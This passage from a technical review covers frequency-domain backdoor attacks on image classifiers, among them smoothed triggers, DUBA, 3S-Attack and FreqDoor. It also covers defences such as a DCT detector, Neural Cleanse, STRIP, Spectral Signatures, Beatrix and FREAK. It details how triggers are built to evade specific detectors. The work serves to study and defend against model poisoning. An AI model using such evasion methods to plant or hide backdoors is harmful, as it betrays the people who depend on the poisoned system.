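How much the false alarms matter depends on where the detector runs. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisoned pictures, it would catch about 490 of them and discard about 1,140 clean ones, which is a minor loss. But a car would be unusable if its detector rejected 12% of ordinary road signs.

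The detector also transfers poorly to new kinds of images. The CIFAR-10 version caught at least 96% of triggered German traffic signs, but it also flagged 63% of the clean ones. After Zeng and colleagues tuned it with 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies, false alarms fell to about 17%, but detection of the blended cartoon fell to 46%. On Chinese traffic signs, similar tuning reduced false alarms from 76% to 25%. Zeng and colleagues call the tuned results satisfactory, but the error rates would probably be too high for a defender who has to process every input.

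### Smoothing the trigger

Zeng and colleagues also designed a trigger to evade their own detector. Passing an ordinary pattern through a low-pass filter was not enough, because the ASR averaged only 75.5% and clean accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. They therefore searched for a better pattern $r$, using a network trained on clean data. For each picture that the network does not yet assign to the target class, the program computes the change $\delta$ that would push it towards that class. It then updates the pattern:

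$$r\leftarrow g*(r+g*\delta)$$

Here $g$ is the low-pass filter and $*$ means applying it to the image. The repeated filtering removes the sharp local spikes that the search would otherwise create.

With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 97.3% and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. Some of that success may not depend on poisoning, because the search is for a pattern that already misleads a clean network.

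On German traffic signs, the original detector detected 55% of the smoothed triggers, and 86% after tuning on examples of them. The tuned CIFAR-10 detector also detected 89% of other low-pass triggers that it was not trained on. Tuning on the simpler filtered patterns had not generalised this way, so training on triggers that are hard to detect helps.

Using the tuned detector on CIFAR-10 inputs cut the ASR to 19.7%. Also cleaning the training set with it lowered the ASR only slightly more, to 18.0%. If the detector misses about a fifth of the poisoned pictures, roughly 1,000 remain in the training set, which is evidently enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

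### DUBA and 3S-Attack

DUBA, the attack in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, aims to hide the trigger in both the pixels and the spectrum. It takes fine detail from a photograph of a dog's ear and mixes it into two wavelet bands of each poisoned picture, but not the finest one. These two bands cover roughly 0.06 to 0.25 cycles per pixel, a range that includes the middle frequencies preferred for watermarks.

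The next step combines the phases of the altered picture with the magnitudes of the clean one, the reverse of what FIBA does. A plot of Fourier magnitudes then shows almost no trace of the alteration. But Zeng and colleagues' detector uses DCT coefficients, which depend on phase as well as magnitude, and the preprint of *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* reports that it still caught about 65% of the pictures at this stage.

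DUBA therefore adds what its designers call deep smoothing. The program applies the DCT twice to the altered picture $p$ and the clean picture $c$, and mixes them in proportion $\lambda$ at each level on the way back. Because the DCT is linear, the whole procedure reduces to

$$\lambda^2 p+(1-\lambda^2)c$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, this is an ordinary blend of 49% altered picture and 51% clean picture. Apart from rounding, the double transform only halves the trigger. A final step masks parts of the trigger at random, more heavily during training than at test time.

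On CIFAR-10, DUBA's attack success rate was above 99% on three networks, with a PSNR of 38.0 dB. The DCT detector caught 49.96% of its triggered pictures, compared with 91.7% for BadNets. The designers count this as evasion but give no false-alarm rate. If the detector flagged only 2.3% of clean pictures, as it did in the original CIFAR-10 tests, catching half of the triggered ones would still be useful.

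*3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) also tries to make poisoned pictures look normal inside the network. The attacker first trains a substitute network on clean data, then applies Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of a picture that influence a decision, to a picture from the target class. The attacker's program dims the unimportant parts and compares the picture's DCT before and after. The coefficients that hardly change, typically 1% to 5% of the total, become the trigger. To poison a picture, the program moves the same coefficients towards the stored values, then limits how far any pixel can change.

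The attack success rate was 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.1% on traffic signs. The DCT detector flagged 1.46% of triggered signs and the same percentage of clean signs, so it could not tell them apart.

In the table below, a dash means that the researchers reported no result.

| Defence | Smoothed trigger | DUBA | 3S-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT detector | 55% caught, 86% after tuning | 50% caught | At most 1.5% caught |
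| Neural Cleanse | – | Escaped | Caught on signs, escaped on animals |
| STRIP | – | Escaped | Escaped |
| Grad-CAM | – | Escaped | Escaped |
| Fine-Pruning | – | Escaped | Escaped |
| Activation Clustering | – | – | Caught |

Activation Clustering sorts the network's internal responses for each label into two groups and checks how cleanly they separate. It detected 3S-Attack on both datasets tested. Although the attack chooses its trigger from features of the target class, the network's internal responses to poisoned images still differed from its responses to ordinary images of that class. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this as the attack's main weakness.

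The two sets of results for the DCT detector also conflict. It caught 58% of FIBA's pictures in the DUBA tests and 99% or more in Yin and colleagues' tests. For WaNet, it caught 69% in the DUBA tests and at most 6% in Yin and colleagues' tests. Yin and colleagues' version of FIBA had a PSNR of only about 15 dB, which would make it much easier to detect. Their WaNet pictures had a PSNR similar to those in the DUBA tests, so the gap for WaNet must have another cause, perhaps the detector's training.

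### Looking for a small patch

Neural Cleanse, from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It reuses the BadNets patch equation, but treats the mask $w$ and pattern $p$ as unknowns. For each possible target label $t$, it solves

$$\min_{w,p}\ \text{loss}\bigl(g((1-w)\odot x+w\odot p),\,t\bigr)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean pictures $x$. The first term rewards pairs that make the model $g$ answer $t$, and the second rewards a small mask. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

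A frequency trigger changes every pixel, but the method can still find some faint, fixed patterns because the mask values they need are small. A mask value of 0.02 everywhere is enough to move pixels by about 2 grey levels. In a 32 × 32 picture, these values add up to about 20, the same total as completely replacing 20 pixels. Li, Xue and colleagues found such patterns with the method in earlier tests.

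Triggers that depend on the picture are a harder problem. In FIBA, the added waves take their phases from the cover image, so no single $p$ reproduces them. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) criticize such methods in general for assuming a static pattern in the pixels and missing triggers such as a change of style. Mixing magnitudes, which Yang and Soatto used to restyle game images, is close to such a change.

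The anomaly scores also vary between studies. Feng and colleagues found that blended images and WaNet scored below the detection threshold of 2. In the DUBA tests, they scored 3.26 and 2.32, both above the threshold, while FIBA scored just below it at 1.92.

### Mixing inputs

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test each input while the model is in use. The program overlays the input on $N$ clean pictures and measures how much the predictions vary:

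$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_i^{(n)}\log_2 y_i^{(n)}$$

Here $y_i^{(n)}$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$th mixture. When an ordinary 8 is mixed with other digits, the model's predictions vary. If the 8 carries a trigger patch for 7, the model keeps predicting 7, so the entropy $H$ is low. Gao and colleagues set the threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs, and overall fewer than 1% of triggered inputs went undetected.

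The method is meant for triggers that work on any picture, and its designers argue that the size of the trigger does not matter. This is plausible for a fixed pattern. Mixing two pictures equally halves the height of every wave in the trigger, but two half-strength pictures also create less background noise than one full-strength picture, so the score of a simple linear detector falls only by a factor of about 1.4.

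A magnitude trigger is more fragile. In the FIBA example, mixing raised the magnitude of one coefficient to 181,000. If the overlaid picture has a magnitude of 160,000 at the same position, the magnitude of the average can be anything from 10,500 to 170,500, depending on the two phases. The trigger is then hard to recognise, so predictions vary as they would for a clean picture and STRIP does not flag the input. That may explain why FIBA went undetected in Feng and colleagues' tests while the blended image was detected. STRIP can still detect some magnitude triggers, however, and it caught at least half of FreqDoor's inputs on two of three models.

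### Outliers inside the network

Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned training pictures by the responses they produce in a trained network. Its name refers to singular values, which measure how widely data vary in different directions. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ from a late layer and subtract their mean $\hat R$.
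3. Find the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most.
4. Give each picture the score $\bigl((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\bigr)^2$.
5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures from each class and train a new network.

The reasoning is that training amplifies a trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label. Poisoned pictures therefore move away from the clean ones in feature space. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

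$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the two mean vectors, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance in any direction. At a share of 5%, the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.5%, the distance rises to about 35. This condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it shows why a small number of poisoned pictures is harder to find.

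Tran and colleagues used single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers on CIFAR-10. With 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on about 90% of triggered images. After they removed the outliers and retrained the network, the rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The method failed when they applied it directly to pixels.

The procedure does not require the trigger to be small or visible. But the defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the program removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes about 7.5% of the data, or 3,750 pictures, even though at most 250 of them are poisoned.

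*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) addresses cases in which the average responses of clean and triggered pictures are too similar to separate. Its method, Beatrix, also examines which features respond together. Suppose two feature detectors give responses of 4 and 0 at one place in a clean picture and 0 and 4 at another, while in a triggered picture both give 2 at both places. Each detector averages 2 in both pictures, but multiplying the two responses at each place and adding the products gives 0 for the clean picture and 8 for the triggered one. Beatrix collects these sums in a table called a Gram matrix, together with versions based on higher powers of the responses.

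The defender supplies about 30 clean pictures per class. For each entry in the table, Beatrix calculates the median and the typical distance from it, then sets an allowed range that extends ten times that distance on either side of the median. An input's score depends on how far its entries fall outside these ranges.

The main test used a "dynamic" attack, in which each picture has its own trigger that rarely works on other pictures. On traffic signs, STRIP caught 87% of inputs with an ordinary shared trigger but only 23% with dynamic ones. Neural Cleanse identified 8 of 43 target classes and wrongly flagged 78 clean classes. Activation Clustering, which detected 3S-Attack, flagged about sixteen clean classes for every poisoned one. Beatrix caught 99.8% of the dynamic inputs.

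At a 1% false-alarm rate, Beatrix also caught 98.5% of inputs triggered by Refool, which spreads a faint reflection across the whole picture. This is encouraging for detecting frequency triggers, but against FreqDoor, Beatrix caught 58% of triggered inputs on one model and only 5% on another.

### Which frequencies the network uses

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, combine the picture's spectrum with the network's response to it. Their detector, FREAK, computes how strongly each Fourier magnitude affects the score of the predicted class:

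$$\frac{\partial f^{c}(x)}{\partial |F(u,v)|}$$

where $f^c(x)$ is the score of the winning class. FREAK marks the 5,000 positions with the largest values and counts the marks in small squares of the spectrum. It then measures how far this map differs from the average map of 32 clean pictures. Another 128 clean pictures establish how much difference is normal.

The idea is that a triggered picture makes the network rely on the attacker's frequencies. Hammoud and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 network:

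| Trigger | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and Ghanem's sensitive frequencies | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.4% |
| FIBA | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| BadNets patch | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| Single wave, as in Barni and colleagues | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blended image | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| WaNet | 2.3% | 2.0% |

These are the best results here for triggers that attackers defined by their transform coefficients. FIBA is harder to catch because it uses low frequencies, which a clean network also relies on. FREAK fails almost completely on blended images and WaNet, which is a serious gap because a defender does not know in advance which kind of trigger to expect. It also needs the model's gradients, which an online service normally does not provide.

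### Cleaning every input

A defender can process every input without deciding which are suspicious, and this works well against fine patterns. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel removes more than 98% of a wave that alternates from one pixel to the next, but leaves 82% of a wave that repeats every ten pixels. Reducing the ten-pixel wave to a tenth of its original strength would take a standard deviation of about 3.4 pixels, enough to make a 32 × 32 picture unrecognisable.

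JPEG compression has a similar limit. In the LADDER tests, light compression disabled FTrojan but not the low-frequency trigger. Hammoud and colleagues say the filters previously tried against FTrojan either failed or greatly reduced clean accuracy. They add that attackers can get around compression and autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild a picture) by processing their poisoned training pictures the same way.

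Regeneration with a diffusion model should be a stronger defence, for the same reasons that it removes watermarks. The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for watermark detectors also applies to a backdoored network. For a CIFAR-10 picture with FTrojan's PSNR of 40.9 dB, the total change $\Delta$ is about 127 grey levels. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 51 levels directly to the pixels, a network that gives the attacker's output for 1% of clean pictures must miss at least 43% of triggered ones, however well the attacker trained it.

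That is a lot of noise for a modest guarantee, and a classifier may lose accuracy if the generative model fills in the wrong details. The theorem offers practically no protection against FreqDoor, whose change to a 224 × 224 picture is about thirty times as large. A generative model might also preserve FreqDoor's shifts in colour and brightness as part of the scene.

### Repairing the model

Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images barely activate, did little to stop the newer attacks. DUBA's ASR did not start to fall until the defender had removed almost 96% of the neurons. With 3S-Attack, clean accuracy fell earlier and faster than the ASR. Yin and colleagues suggest that the trigger activates many of the same neurons as ordinary features, so pruning damages both.

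Continuing to train on clean data is another option. Neural attention distillation, for example, uses a second "teacher" network to guide the retraining. However, clean pictures contain no trigger, so training on them does little to directly correct the network's response to it. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, retraining the last layers on Swedish signs weakened the backdoor without removing it. Filtering the training data and training a new network addresses the cause, but requires access to that data and a full training run.

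### What a defender can do in each position

The choice of defence depends on what the attacker controls and what the defender can inspect.

| Attacker's position | Checks before use | Checks during use |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies some data | DCT detector, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering on the training set, then retraining | All input checks |
| Does the whole training | Neural Cleanse, pruning, further training on trusted data | Beatrix, FREAK, STRIP, DCT detector |
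| Distributes a finished model | The same, if the defender has the model's files | With access only to predictions, STRIP, DCT detector and input cleaning |

The defender is strongest in the first position, with access to the poisoned pictures and full control over training. In the other two, the attacker can also shape the network's internal responses during training, which makes detection with Beatrix and FREAK harder than when the attacker can only poison the data.

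Federated learning splits these powers between the participants and the server. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the Spectral Signatures score in this setting. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier evaluations that existing defences have notable limitations against triggers spread over many frequencies.

### Gaps in the tests

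Most of these experiments test a new attack against an old defence, or a new defence against an old attack. The DCT detector that 3S-Attack evaded had not been trained on 3S-Attack pictures, and tuning greatly improved the same kind of detector against the smoothed trigger. An attacker could then include the tuned detector in the search for the next trigger. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against an attacker who deliberately manipulates entropy, but Yin and colleagues did not try Spectral Signatures, Beatrix or FREAK, and the original tests of DUBA did not include them either.

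Low false-alarm rates can also be misleading when attacks are rare. At its best balance of results on ImageNet, FREAK caught nearly every trigger with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If one input in 10,000 carried a trigger, a detector with those rates would raise about 140 false alarms for each trigger it caught. Someone would have to review the flagged inputs, or the system would have to reject them.

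Real image pipelines could raise the false-positive rate. Phones sharpen pictures and suppress noise, and websites resize and recompress them, all of which changes the high frequencies of clean images. When Zeng and colleagues changed only the dataset, from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, the DCT detector flagged most clean pictures. Results for large models are also uncertain, since the FreqDoor tests covered only three vision-language models.
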